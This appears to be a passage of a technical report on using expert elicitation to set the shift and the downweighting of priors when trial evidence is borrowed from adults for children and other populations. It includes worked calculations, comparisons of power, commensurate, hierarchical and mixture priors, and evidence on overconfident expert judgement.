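# Using expert judgement to set the shift and downweighting of priors when evidence is carried between populations

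## Carrying evidence from one population to another

In medical statistics, extrapolation means using trial results from one group of patients to estimate how well a treatment works in another. The group with most of the evidence is the source population, and the group being studied with its help is the target population. The source is usually adults and the target children, but the same problem arises between common and rare diseases, and between middle-aged and very old patients. Statisticians call the practice borrowing. Analysts who borrow must decide how far the treatment effect differs between the two populations and how much weight to give the source evidence. They can rarely determine either from the available data, so they often use elicitation, a formal procedure for expressing an expert's knowledge as a probability distribution.

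### Effects, priors and combined trials

A treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes compared with an alternative, such as a placebo. A trial gives only an estimate of this effect, since another sample of patients would have given a different one. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, and an interval of about two standard errors either side of the estimate covers the true effect roughly 95 per cent of the time.

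Bayesian statistics describes an unknown effect with a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before the analyst uses the target data, and the posterior is the distribution updated with those data. A prior can come from earlier trials or clinicians' knowledge.

A meta-analysis takes a weighted average of the results of several trials, with more weight on the more precise ones. A network meta-analysis does the same jointly for three or more treatments. It can also compare two treatments that no trial has compared directly, if a chain of other comparisons connects them. Both methods are forms of evidence synthesis, the statistical combination of results from several studies.

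### Why target evidence is thin

Children fall ill with many of the same diseases as adults, but less often, so fewer of them are eligible for any trial. Walker, Phillips and Dias (2023), in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for incorporating adult clinical trial data*, add that companies are wary of the extra effort and that families may not want the burden of taking part. There is also an ethical duty to keep the number of children in trials small. Most trials that go ahead are small. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics of pediatric interventional drug trials registered between 2015 and 2024*, counted 2,928 drug-treatment trials open only to children, and 67.5 per cent enrolled 100 participants or fewer. Yearly registrations fell slightly over the decade.

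The problem is worse for rare diseases. Up to 36 million people in the European Union have one of more than 7,000 rare diseases, according to Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, so few people have any single disease. *Trends in orphan medicinal products approvals in the European Union between 2010–2022* found a median of 166 patients in the main trials behind EU approvals of medicines for rare diseases. Trials in children with rare diseases are smaller still, with a median of 34 patients in *A survey of registered pharmacological clinical trials on rare neurological diseases*.

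Older patients are a different case because there are plenty of them, but trials leave them out. Of the phase 3 trials reviewed in *Eligibility criteria in phase 3 randomized controlled trials in gastric cancer*, 47.8 per cent set an upper age limit, most often 75. Even without a limit, few may enrol. Stüdemann, Gollasch and Engeli (2026) report in *Availability of age-stratified evidence for GLP1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors* that only 11 participants (0.6 per cent) in STEP 1, a large trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, were 75 or older. Patel, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusion of older adults in UK clinical research*, found that people over 85 made up 3.2 per cent of recruits to British studies, and that their share was falling. That is above their share of the general population (2.4 per cent) but far below their share of people who are ill. Physical and cognitive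 impairment and multiple long-term conditions make recruitment harder.

### Ignore, pool or borrow in part

An analyst with a small target trial and a large body of source evidence can take one of two crude options, ignoring the source data or pooling everything as if the populations were the same, or choose from a range of compromises between them. In health technology assessment, the field that advises health services on which treatments to fund, *Methods for information-sharing in network meta-analysis* (Nikolaidis, Woods and colleagues, 2025) calls the two crude options "splitting" and "lumping" respectively.

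Splitting avoids any false assumption of similarity. But as Walker and colleagues point out, it leaves the evidence on children as sparse as before.

Lumping has the opposite fault, because the larger body of evidence dominates the result. Walker and colleagues pooled 16 trials of aprepitant, a drug against the vomiting that chemotherapy causes, 12 of them in adults and four in children. The adult trials alone gave a risk ratio of 0.672, meaning that the drug cut the risk of vomiting by about a third. The children's trials gave 0.768, a smaller benefit. All 16 together gave 0.698, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.656 to 0.740, which excludes the estimate from the children's trials. Evrenoglou, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing information across patient subgroups to draw conclusions from sparse treatment networks*, warn that the larger body of evidence also dominates if an analyst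 uses the source result unaltered as the prior for the target.

Partial borrowing lies between analysing a population alone and pooling it fully with others. *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials* gives a hypothetical case built around an HIV trial. The estimated reduction in the failure rate among the youngest children was 10 percentage points when they were analysed alone, 3 under full pooling and 4 under partial borrowing. Results can also vary widely between methods of partial borrowing. When Nikolaidis and colleagues applied a series of sharing models to one treatment for severe sepsis, the odds ratio ranged from 0.55 to 0.90. The cost per year of healthy life gained ranged from £16,000 to £52,000, a difference that can decide whether a health service pays for a drug. Whether a further trial was needed also depended on the model.

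### A worked example

Suppose trials in adults give an effect of −0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, and a small trial in children gives −0.20 with a standard error of 0.30. These effects could be log odds ratios for a bad outcome, where zero means no difference and negative values favour the treatment. On its own, the children's trial leaves the effect in children very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.79 to +0.39.

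An expert who knows the disease in both age groups, but has not seen the children's results, expects the benefit to be somewhat smaller in children. On a scale where higher values mean less benefit, the expert's best guess is that the effect in children is 0.10 above the effect in adults, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The expert is therefore 95 per cent confident that the difference lies between −0.19 and +0.39, and sees about a one in four chance that children benefit more than adults.

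The best guess of +0.10 is the shift, also called the location parameter. Throughout, **the shift is the effect in the target population minus the effect in the source population**. When negative effects favour the treatment, a positive shift means a smaller benefit in the target. The order of subtraction varies between papers, so it needs checking in each one. Walker and colleagues also take child minus adult, but Evrenoglou and colleagues subtract the target effect from the source effect. A positive value in their model is therefore a negative shift here.

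The 0.15 is the between-population standard deviation, a scale parameter for the uncertainty about how far the true effects in the two populations differ. The larger it is, the more it downweights the source evidence.

The calculation has three steps.

1. **Move the source estimate.** −0.50 + 0.10 = −0.40. This is the centre of the prior for children.
2. **Widen it.** Two separate uncertainties now surround that number, the sampling error of the adult trials and the expert's doubt about the shift. If they are independent, their squares add: 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0325. The square root is 0.18, so the prior is −0.40 (0.18).
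3. **Combine it with the children's data.** Each piece of evidence gets a weight equal to one divided by its squared standard error, which statisticians call its precision. The prior has a precision of 1/0.0325 = 30.8 and the children's trial 1/0.30² = 11.1, which makes 41.9 in all. The posterior mean is (30.8 × −0.40 + 11.1 × −0.20)/41.9, or about −0.35. Its standard deviation is 1/√41.9, or about 0.15.

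Full pooling skips the first two steps, so the adult trials keep their full precision of 1/0.10² = 100, compared with 11.1 for the children's trial. The pooled result is −0.47 (0.095). The expert's doubt reduced the precision of the adult evidence from 100 to 30.8.

The shift and the downweighting do different work, which shows when each enters alone:

| Analysis | Prior for children | Posterior | 95% interval | Weight on children's data |
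|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's data only | none | −0.20 (0.30) | −0.79 to +0.39 | 100% |
| Full pooling | −0.50 (0.10) | −0.47 (0.095) | −0.66 to −0.28 | 10% |
| Shift only | −0.40 (0.10) | −0.38 (0.095) | −0.57 to −0.19 | 10% |
| Downweighting only | −0.50 (0.18) | −0.42 (0.15) | −0.72 to −0.12 | 27% |
| Shift and downweighting | −0.40 (0.18) | −0.35 (0.15) | −0.65 to −0.04 | 27% |

Shifting the prior without downweighting it changes the estimate but leaves the standard deviation as small as under full pooling, which is right only if the expert knows the shift exactly. Downweighting alone increases the standard deviation and gives the children's own data more weight, but the prior is still centred on the adult value. With both, the standard deviation is half that from the children's trial alone, roughly what a trial nearly four times as large would give. A good part of this gain depends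 on the expert's judgement.

*Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation* (Röver and Friede, 2018) describes the same structure with the shift centred on zero. One study measures the effect of interest directly, and the other measures it plus an offset of uncertain size. Many of the named families of priors for borrowing reduce to this arithmetic when there is a single source study with a fixed discount.

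### Why the data seldom fix the two quantities

Expert judgement is useful even when there are results from both populations, because those results may give little information about the shift or the between-population standard deviation. In the worked example, the observed difference between children and adults is −0.20 − (−0.50) = +0.30. Its standard error is √(0.10² + 0.30²), or 0.32, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from −0.32 to +0.92. A single difference also can't separate the two quantities, since a shift of +0.30 with no further uncertainty accounts for it, and so does a shift of zero with a large between-population standard deviation. More adult trials would not help much, because they provide information about how adult trials differ from one another, not how children differ from adults.

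One could still estimate the shift from the data. Walker and colleagues did this with the aprepitant trials, giving the shift a vague prior, one so wide that it favours no particular value. The risk ratio for children was 0.766 (0.687 to 0.848), against 0.768 (0.689 to 0.849) from the children's trials alone, so the adult evidence added almost nothing. With no limit on how far the populations may differ, the adult effect carries no information about the effect in children. Walker and colleagues nevertheless favour this kind of model because it does not assume that adults and children respond alike, and they note that an informative prior could replace the vague one. Expert judgement could be used to set that informative prior.

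Another approach is to use the observed difference between the populations as the prior for the shift. Evrenoglou and colleagues offer this as one of their two options and acknowledge the drawback that it uses the target data twice. In the worked example, a shift of +0.30 (0.32) turns the adult result into a prior of −0.20 (0.33), and combining that prior with the children's result gives −0.20 (0.22). The standard error falls from 0.30 to 0.22 without any new information about children.

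The between-population standard deviation is, if anything, harder to estimate. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) examined the closely related problem of estimating how much true effects vary when there are only two studies. The usual estimate takes the squared difference between the two results, subtracts both squared standard errors and halves what is left. A negative estimate is set to zero. For the worked example, the calculation gives (0.09 − 0.01 − 0.09)/2, which is negative, so the usual method would estimate no variation and pool the two populations completely.

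That zero is weak evidence that the true effects are the same. Friede and colleagues simulated 15,000 pairs of studies in each of a range of settings. In the setting nearest to the worked example, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.1, the estimate was zero in 68 per cent of runs when the true effects were identical, 65 per cent when they varied by about as much as the expert here supposes, and 39 per cent when they varied substantially. The estimate was also zero for two real studies of romiplostim, a drug for a bleeding disorder, which covered patients with and without a spleen. Their odds ratios for needing rescue medication were 0.27 and 0.13, a roughly twofold difference.

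So the number has to come from somewhere else, and its value matters. Suppose three experts agree on a shift of +0.10 but give standard deviations of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.50. The posteriors are −0.38 (0.10), −0.35 (0.15) and −0.25 (0.26). The first two point to a benefit, while the third leaves open whether the treatment works in children. The observed difference of +0.30 does little to help choose between them, since it is only about 1.6 times as probable under the smallest standard deviation as under the largest. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) makes the general point that the choice of prior usually has little impact when there are many studies, but its exact form may become crucial when there are few, because one cannot count on the data to outweigh it.

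Experts can help because they know things that are not in the outcome data, such as how the disease develops at different ages, how a child's body absorbs and clears the drug, and whether the dose reaches the same concentration. They can also answer questions put in terms they understand. Ren, Oakley and Stevens (2017), in *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity*, ask for the range of treatment effects an expert would expect and work back to a standard deviation, and *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) suggests asking how far apart two comparable studies could be at most. In the worked example, a standard deviation of 0.15 means that, after allowing for the shift, the odds ratios in adults and children would differ by more than a factor of about 1.34 only one time in twenty, which is a claim a clinician can dispute. The approach has a precedent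 in work by Schoenfeld and colleagues, cited by Röver and Friede, which used adult data to support a paediatric trial, with an elicited value for the variation between the two.

Besides judgement, another outside source is the differences observed between other pairs of populations. Where many comparable pairs exist, these differences show directly how large a difference is normal. *The Quantification of Replicability* prefers this method in genomics, where such pairs are plentiful. There are usually few such pairs for a particular drug in adults and children, although observational studies or health records may fill part of the gap.

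*How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* argues that downweighting adult data introduces an arbitrary element, and that discounting a well-planned, randomised and blinded trial is to some extent contradictory. It suggests selecting the most relevant source patients instead, for example young adults when the target is adolescents. The charge of contradiction seems too strong, because the discount reflects doubt about the trial's relevance, not its quality. Selecting young adults is sensible where the data allow it, but some age gap remains and someone still has to judge its size. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues reviewed 218 statistical methods for extrapolation and found no consensus on how to assess the similarity of two populations and little guidance on how much borrowing is acceptable. An elicited value is open to the same complaint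 unless the expert gives reasons for it and the analyst fixes it before seeing the target results.

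## Where the shift and the downweighting enter the model

Before asking an expert about downweighting, an analyst has to know which number the statistical model requires. The worked example used a between-population standard deviation. Other models use an exponent, a variance around a common mean, or a probability. Wang and colleagues searched the literature up to 30 June 2025 and found 218 methods in 159 papers. Of these, 184 are Bayesian, 25 are frequentist and use no prior, and nine come from causal inference and adjust for measured differences between patients. Most of the Bayesian methods belong to four families: power priors, commensurate priors, hierarchical models and mixture priors.

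### Four scale parameters

Suppose one source study gives an estimate y with standard error σ, so the source variance is σ². Let θ be the true effect in the target population. Each family turns y and σ into a prior for θ, and each has its own scale parameter.

The analyst builds a power prior by raising the likelihood of the source data to an exponent a₀ between 0 and 1. The likelihood measures how well each possible value of the effect fits the data. For a normal estimate y of the effect θ, with variance σ², it is proportional to exp(−(y − θ)²/2σ²). Raising it to the power a₀ multiplies the term inside the outer brackets by a₀, which gives another normal curve around y with variance σ²/a₀. An exponent of 1 pools the source data fully, and an exponent of 0 discards them. Values in between reduce the source study's effective sample size, so with a₀ = 0.25, 400 adults count as much as 100 would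 under full pooling.

A commensurate prior lets the true effects in the two populations differ. The target effect follows a normal distribution around the source effect with variance β², where β is the between-population standard deviation. As in the worked example, the two variances add, so the prior for θ has variance σ² + β². Wang and colleagues write the scale parameter as a precision, 1/β², and call it τ, so a large τ means close agreement between the populations. In meta-analysis τ usually means a standard deviation, and a large value means wide disagreement.

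In a hierarchical model, the source and target effects are two draws from a common distribution with an unknown mean and variance ν², the heterogeneity variance. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, derive the prior for the target effect θ when only the source study informs the mean. Given the source study, the mean is centred at y with variance σ² + ν², which covers sampling error and the distance between the source effect and the mean. The target effect also varies around the mean, which adds another ν² and gives the prior for θ a variance of σ² + 2ν². Because ν measures how far each population lies from the mean and β measures how far the populations lie from each other, β² = 2ν².

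A mixture prior is a weighted average of two distributions, w × (informative prior) + (1 − w) × (vague prior). The informative prior comes from the source data, and the vague prior is wide enough to carry little information. The weight w is the prior probability that the source evidence applies to the target population.

| Family | Scale parameter | Prior variance, one source study | Full pooling at | No borrowing at |
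|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power prior | exponent a₀ | σ²/a₀ | 1 | 0 |
| Commensurate prior | between-population variance β² | σ² + β² | 0 | very large values |
| Hierarchical model | heterogeneity variance ν² | σ² + 2ν² | 0 | very large values |
| Mixture prior | weight w | depends on both parts | 1 | 0 |

### Converting one into another

With a single source study and fixed scale parameters, the power prior, commensurate prior and hierarchical model all give a normal prior around y. They are the same prior whenever their variances match:

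σ²/a₀ = σ² + β² = σ² + 2ν²

Solving for the exponent gives

**a₀ = σ²/(σ² + 2ν²) = 1/(1 + 2ν²/σ²)**

and, in the other direction, β² = σ²(1/a₀ − 1). Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Power priors for replication studies*, credit the result to Chen and Ibrahim, who published it in 2006. In the worked example β was 0.15 and σ was 0.10, so the expert had in effect chosen an exponent of 0.31. That matches the fall in the precision of the adult evidence from 100 to 30.8.

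The formula contains σ², which depends on how many patients the source study enrolled, not on how similar the populations are. An expert who gives a between-population standard deviation of 0.2 on the log odds ratio scale thinks that the odds ratios in adults and children would differ by more than a factor of about 1.5 only one time in twenty. If the adult evidence has a standard error of 0.2, the exponent is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.50. If the standard error is 0.05, the exponent is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.04), or about 0.06. The expert's opinion is the same in both cases, but the smaller standard error requires roughly 16 times as many adult patients.

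The problem is worse in the other direction, when the expert chooses the exponent. An expert who says that the adult data should "count for half" has set β = σ, probably without knowing it. This allows the odds ratios to differ by a factor of up to about 1.5 with the smaller body of evidence, but only about 1.1 with the larger one. The expert may not believe at all that the odds ratios are so nearly identical. An exponent elicited without reference to the size of the source data therefore has no stable meaning.

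Opinions differ on how serious this is. Wang and colleagues list simplicity and interpretability as the power prior's main advantages. Pawel and colleagues call its exponent "an abstract quantity disconnected from actual scientific phenomena", and Röver and Friede find a fixed value hard to specify. The exponent is easy to interpret as a fraction of the patients in one dataset, but it is a poor way to express a belief about two populations, which is usually what the expert has.

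Estimating the exponent from the data does not solve the problem. Pawel and colleagues tried this with a psychology experiment whose original study, in 1,577 people, found a standardised effect of 0.21. One replication also found 0.21. With a uniform prior on the exponent, they still obtained a 95 per cent interval for it from 0.12 to 1. They also show that perfect agreement between two studies can raise the probability that the exponent exceeds 0.8 from 0.20 to 0.28 at most.

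### Why a fixed discount wears off

An analyst can downweight source evidence by dividing its sampling variance σ² by a weight a₀ or by adding a between-population variance β². The two methods can give the same prior today but very different priors after more source trials have reported, because σ²/a₀ shrinks towards zero as σ² does, while σ² + β² never falls below β². The table starts from a standard error of 0.2 for the adult evidence, where a₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.2 give the same prior variance, and then shows smaller standard errors as that evidence accumulates. The last two columns show the weight on a children's trial with a standard error of 0.30.

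| Source standard error | Prior SD, a₀ fixed at 0.5 | Prior SD, β fixed at 0.2 | Weight on children's data, a₀ fixed | Weight on children's data, β fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 47% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 18% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 5% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.2% | 31% |

With the exponent fixed, a large enough body of adult evidence overwhelms the children's trial, even if the analyst has discounted the adult evidence by half. Wang and colleagues note that the source contributes in proportion to a₀ times its sample size, so a very large source can dominate even when the target data conflict with it. With β fixed, the children's trial keeps at least 31 per cent of the weight however many adults enrol. This is more sensible, because more adult data do not settle how children differ from adults.

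Röver and Friede give two clinical examples. In the first, a randomised trial in 20 children with Alport syndrome, an inherited kidney disease, drew on an observational study of 70 patients. In the second, a planned heart failure trial could draw on an earlier trial of 3,445 patients. Both analyses gave ν a half-normal prior, the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero, with a scale of 0.5 for Alport syndrome and 0.25 for heart failure. The analysts expected less heterogeneity in heart failure, yet they kept a smaller fraction of the source evidence. The Alport prior was equivalent to 26 patients, or 37 per cent of the source study, and the heart failure prior to 399, or 12 per cent. The difference comes from the standard errors of the source estimates, which were 0.45 for Alport syndrome and 0.077 for heart failure. In the heart failure example, doubt about similarity accounts for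 0.125 of the prior's total variance of 0.131, so a much larger earlier trial would have added almost nothing.

In the Alport syndrome example, when ν had a distribution instead of a fixed value, scales of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 gave priors equivalent to data from 46, 27 and 13 patients. Changing the distribution's shape while holding its median constant only varied that number between 23 and 27. Shape did matter in the extremes, where the heaviest-tailed distributions allowed enormous differences between the studies. It seems reasonable to spend most of an expert's time on the typical size of the difference and to settle the shape afterwards.

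When there are several source studies, treating their biases as independent can understate the uncertainty about how the populations differ. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) shows that power priors can be rewritten with an added variance for each historical study, as if each had its own independent bias. Independent biases average out. If 12 equally precise adult trials each have a bias with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bias of their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√12, or about 0.06. But any difference between children and adults affects the comparison with all 12 trials, so it does not average out. The analyst should therefore add the between-population variance once, after combining the source trials.

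A similar mistake is possible in a hierarchical model. If the analyst treats the children's trial as one more draw from the distribution of adult trials, ν describes how much adult trials vary, and the model also uses ν for the gap between adults and children. Consistent adult trials then produce heavy borrowing, even if children respond differently. The analyst can avoid this by adding a level to the model, so that trials vary within each population and the populations vary around a common mean.

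### What a mixture weight means

There is no simple conversion for w, because a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution is not a normal distribution. Pawel and colleagues conjecture that a mixture could be rewritten as an average over two values of the power prior's exponent, but leave this for later work.

The effect of a weight of 0.5 depends on how wide the vague part is, so that weight does not necessarily mean half borrowing. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows that many different pairs of weight and variance lead to practically the same conclusions. In the worked example, the informative part is −0.40 (0.18), the vague part is centred at zero, and the children's trial gives −0.20 (0.30). With w = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the vague part, the informative part has 72 per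 cent of the weight after the analysis. Raising that standard deviation to 10 makes the "no borrowing" option vaguer but increases the informative part's weight to 96 per cent, so the analysis borrows more.

A very wide distribution spreads its probability over effects nobody would expect, so it predicts any particular result poorly and loses weight when the data arrive. To get back to 72 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, the analyst would have to start from w = 0.10. An elicited weight is therefore incomplete without the variance that goes with it. Ratta and colleagues observe that analysts commonly set the weight from stakeholders' confidence in the source and fix the variance by convention, usually at that of a single observation. They recommend choosing the two together.

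The weight also changes with the target data. It falls when they conflict with the source, and it can rise above its initial value. In *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2026) propose a modified method that makes the initial weight an upper limit. They divide the evidence in favour of the source by the largest value it could take for any target result. Under standard assumptions, the initial weight also limits the fraction of the source's effective sample size that the analysis can borrow. Asking an expert how much the adult data should count at most would then be a well-defined question, although the answer would still be a fraction of a particular dataset.

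### Adding a shift

In their usual form, all four families centre the source-based prior on the source estimate, which sets the shift to zero whatever the value of the scale parameter.

Write m for the expert's best guess at the shift, target minus source. It enters each family as follows:

- **Power prior:** move the centre from y to y + m after discounting, which gives a normal prior with mean y + m and variance σ²/a₀.
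- **Commensurate prior:** let the target effect vary around the source effect plus m. The prior has mean y + m and variance σ² + β².
- **Hierarchical model:** give the target population a mean that is m higher than the source population's. The two effects are then alike only after allowing for m.
- **Mixture prior:** move the informative part by m. The vague part needs a centre of its own, which matters less the wider that part is.

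The analyst risks counting the same doubt twice. In the worked example, the expert's standard deviation of 0.15 already expresses the uncertainty about the shift. If the analyst also applied the equivalent exponent of 0.31, the prior variance would be 0.0325 + 0.0225 = 0.055, and the precision would be 18 instead of the 31 implied by the expert's answer. A second discount is justified only if it accounts for a separate problem, such as poor conduct of the source trials.

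### Additive and proportional shifts

An additive shift adds a fixed amount to the effect, and a proportional shift multiplies it by a factor k. The names are confusing because the same shift can be proportional on one scale and additive on another. Walker and colleagues call theirs a "proportional effects" model because the risk ratio in children is a multiple of the risk ratio in adults. Their analysis uses the log scale, where that multiple becomes an added constant, so this report calls the shift additive. For aprepitant they estimated a multiple of 1.143 (1.004 to 1.291), so the risk ratio was about 14 per cent higher in children. A meta-regression, with age group as a variable to explain differences between trials, gave nearly the same figure, 1.139.

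The same aprepitant results fit a proportional shift equally well. The log risk ratio was −0.397 in adults and −0.264 in children, so children had about 66 per cent of the adult effect. The two descriptions agree for aprepitant and disagree for any drug with a different effect in adults:

| Risk ratio in adults | Children, additive shift (risk ratio × 1.143) | Children, proportional shift (log risk ratio × 0.66) |
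|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.93 |

For a weak drug, the additive shift turns a small benefit in adults into a slight harm in children, whereas a proportional shift with a positive factor cannot change the direction of an effect. The choice between additive and proportional shifts is especially important in a network meta-analysis, where one elicited answer may have to be applied to several treatments of different strengths.

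A proportional shift also affects the downweighting. If the multiplier k has mean k̄ and standard deviation s, and is independent of the source estimate, the prior variance is k̄²σ² + s²(y² + σ²). The second term, which comes from uncertainty about k, grows with the size of the source effect. Suppose an expert says that children get 80 per cent of the adult effect, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. For the adult effect of −0.50 (0.10), this gives a prior of −0.40 (0.17), almost the same as the additive version. For an adult effect of −0.10 (0.10), it gives −0.08 (0.09), which is more certain than the adult evidence. The additive judgement, +0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, would give 0.00 (0.18). An analyst should use a proportional shift only if the expert believes that a treatment which does little in adults also does little in children.

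### Borrowing the variation between trials

Some models borrow evidence between populations without a shift or a scale parameter. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to vary from trial to trial, and four children's trials are too few to estimate that variation well. When Walker and colleagues analysed the four trials alone, the risk ratio was 0.754, with an interval from 0.468 to 1.1. When they assumed that the variation was the same in adults and children but kept the effects separate, the risk ratio was 0.762 (0.656 to 0.862). The second interval was about a third as wide on the log scale and excluded a risk ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

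The gain is large, and the assumption behind it is easy to overlook. Walker and colleagues say that paediatric oncologists would need to judge whether antiemetic trials in children vary as much as those in adults. An analyst who elicits only the shift and the between-population standard deviation does not obtain that judgement.

### What happens in a network meta-analysis

The review by Wang and colleagues leaves out network meta-analysis, where little has been published on borrowing between populations. Nikolaidis, Woods and Palmer (2021), in *Classifying information-sharing methods*, found 89 papers on sharing information in meta-analysis and network meta-analysis, but only eight dealt with different populations. The later comparison by Nikolaidis and colleagues, which gave the wide range of results for severe sepsis, is therefore useful evidence of how the families behave in practice.

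Adults were the target population and children the source, the reverse of the usual direction. There were 17 trials in 2,300 adults and 11 trials in 4,071 children, nearly 3,500 of whom came from a single trial that found no effect. Nikolaidis and colleagues applied each method with both a fixed-effect and a random-effects model. The fixed-effect model assumes one true effect within each population after adjustment for trial characteristics.

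In the fixed-effect analysis, the commensurate prior and the hierarchical model stayed close to the result from adults alone, while the mixture prior came close to full pooling. The power prior moved steadily from the adult-only result to full pooling as its exponent rose. The treatment had about an 80 per cent chance of being cost-effective with little sharing, and about a 10 per cent chance with strong sharing. Under random effects the order changed, and the commensurate prior was close to full pooling. The type of method is therefore a poor guide to how much information it borrows.

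The power prior gave its strangest results under random effects. For a wide range of exponents, the estimate for adults was further from the adults-only result than it was under full pooling. Nikolaidis and colleagues trace this to the one large trial, which supplied nearly all the source information when the exponent was below 0.2. The random-effects weights suggest why. Each trial's weight is roughly 1/(σ²/a₀ + ν²), where ν² is now the variation between trials. For a large trial with σ² = 0.005, a small one with σ² = 0.25, and ν² = 0.10, the large trial has about three times the weight of the small one at a₀ = 1 and about 17 times at a₀ = 0.1. Lowering the exponent therefore reduces the source's total influence but also shifts the relative weight within the source toward large trials.

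Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that this may limit the use of structured elicitation for the exponent. Their objection is strong, because an expert who lowers the exponent to be cautious could move the estimate further towards the source. This can't happen with a single source study. When there are several, it is safer to combine the source trials first and then discount the combined result.

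Their commensurate prior also shows how hard a scale parameter is to interpret until it is translated. The prior switched between minimal sharing and strong sharing, which meant a precision of about 20. Few clinicians could comment on that number. It corresponds to a between-population standard deviation of 1/√20, or 0.22, so even "strong" sharing allowed the odds ratios in adults and children to differ by a factor of about 1.55.

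Statistical fit is little help in choosing between the forms. For aprepitant, the usual measures barely distinguished full pooling from the models with separate effects. Walker and colleagues note that the conventional rule would have selected full pooling, which they consider probably inappropriate. Nikolaidis and colleagues argue that a worse fit can be acceptable. If the source trials are better than the target trials, conflict between them may be a reason to borrow more, and that decision again requires clinical judgement.

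### Matching the form to the expert's knowledge

Wang and colleagues say that it is not always clear how to defend a particular prior for the power prior's exponent, that similarity in a commensurate prior is hard to quantify and often needs clinical justification, and that mixture weights may have to come from expert judgement. Some papers that fix the exponent in advance give no formal method for choosing it. The best protection against these problems is to ask the expert for a quantity they can reason about and have the analyst convert it into the model's parameter.

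For two populations, that quantity will usually be the between-population standard deviation. Clinicians can say how far apart two odds ratios might be, and their answer remains valid when results from another adult trial are published. The heterogeneity standard deviation ν makes more sense for someone who has seen a class of drugs used in many age groups or diseases. With only two populations, the common mean doesn't correspond to anything clinical, so it is easier to ask about the difference between the populations and divide its standard deviation by √2 to get ν.

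The exponent suits an expert who weighs evidence by number of patients and would, say, count four adults as equal to one child. The analyst should show the expert the size of the source study, express the answer as a number of patients, and ask again if the source data change. The exponent also suits doubt that scales with sampling error. For instance, patients treated in the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so a trial analysed without allowing for this has less information than you would expect from its number of patients.

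A mixture weight suits an either-or belief. For example, if a drug acts on a receptor that may not be mature in infants, the adult evidence is either highly relevant or nearly useless. The expert can give a probability that it is relevant, provided the analyst has decided how wide the vague component of the prior should be.

The reason for the expected difference often determines whether the shift is proportional or additive. If children reach only four-fifths of the adult drug concentration, an expert may think of their effect as a fraction of the adult effect, which is a proportional shift. A flaw in how the trials measured outcomes might instead change every result by a similar amount, whatever the treatment's strength, which calls for an additive shift.

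## How expert judgements go wrong

Experts can give poor answers even when asked for the right quantity, because people judge uncertain quantities with mental shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics. These usually work well, especially for someone with long experience, but they can cause biases, or errors that tend to go in one direction. A bias can distort the shift, the between-population standard deviation or both.

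The classic experiments on these biases mostly used students or general-knowledge questions, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. Clinicians know their patients much better than students know the answers to such questions, so the results may not fully apply to clinicians. Forecasts of trial results are closer to the task, but they concern the outcome of one trial rather than the difference between two populations.

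### Ranges that are too narrow

An expert is well calibrated if about 90 per cent of their 90 per cent ranges contain the truth. One range can't show this, so researchers ask for ranges on many quantities and count how many contain the true value. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) summarised several such studies. Judges set each range so that they thought the truth had a 1 per cent chance of falling below it and a 1 per cent chance of falling above it. In most studies the truth fell outside these 98 per cent ranges about 30 per cent of the time, instead of 2 per cent. Both sophisticated and naive judges made this error, and scoring systems that rewarded good calibration did not remove it.

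Tversky and Kahneman attribute overconfidence to people starting from their best estimate and moving outwards too little. They tested this with 24 quantities, such as the distance between two cities. One group named values that they thought the truth had a 10 per cent chance of falling below or exceeding. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds for each. Without bias, the odds would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, as events they considered 10 per cent likely happened 24 per cent of the time. Asking for odds instead made the second group too cautious, and they gave an average probability of 34 per cent to events that happened 26 per cent of the time.

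Overconfidence also appears when specialists forecast trials. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020) asked 71 neurology experts to forecast the main result of a large trial in stroke, multiple sclerosis or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis that was within six months of closing. Only 44 per cent of the experts gave a 95 per cent range that contained the actual result. But the study covered only three trials, so one surprising result could make many experts wrong at once.

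Other forecasters have done better. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a group of volunteers forecast the number of cases two weeks ahead, and their combined 90 per cent ranges contained the actual number 69 per cent of the time. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists estimated, for each of their patients, how long the worst and best 10 per cent of similar patients would live. Of the 102 patients, 10 per cent died sooner than the lower estimate and 17 per cent lived longer than the upper one, so the 80 per cent ranges contained 73 per cent of the outcomes.

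| Judgement | Stated range | Contained the truth | Ranges should have been wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge quantities | 98% | about 70% | 2.2 |
| Neurologists on trial results | 95% | 44% | 3.4 |
| Group forecasts of COVID-19 cases | 90% | 69% | 1.6 |
| Oncologists on their patients' survival | 80% | 73% | 1.2 |

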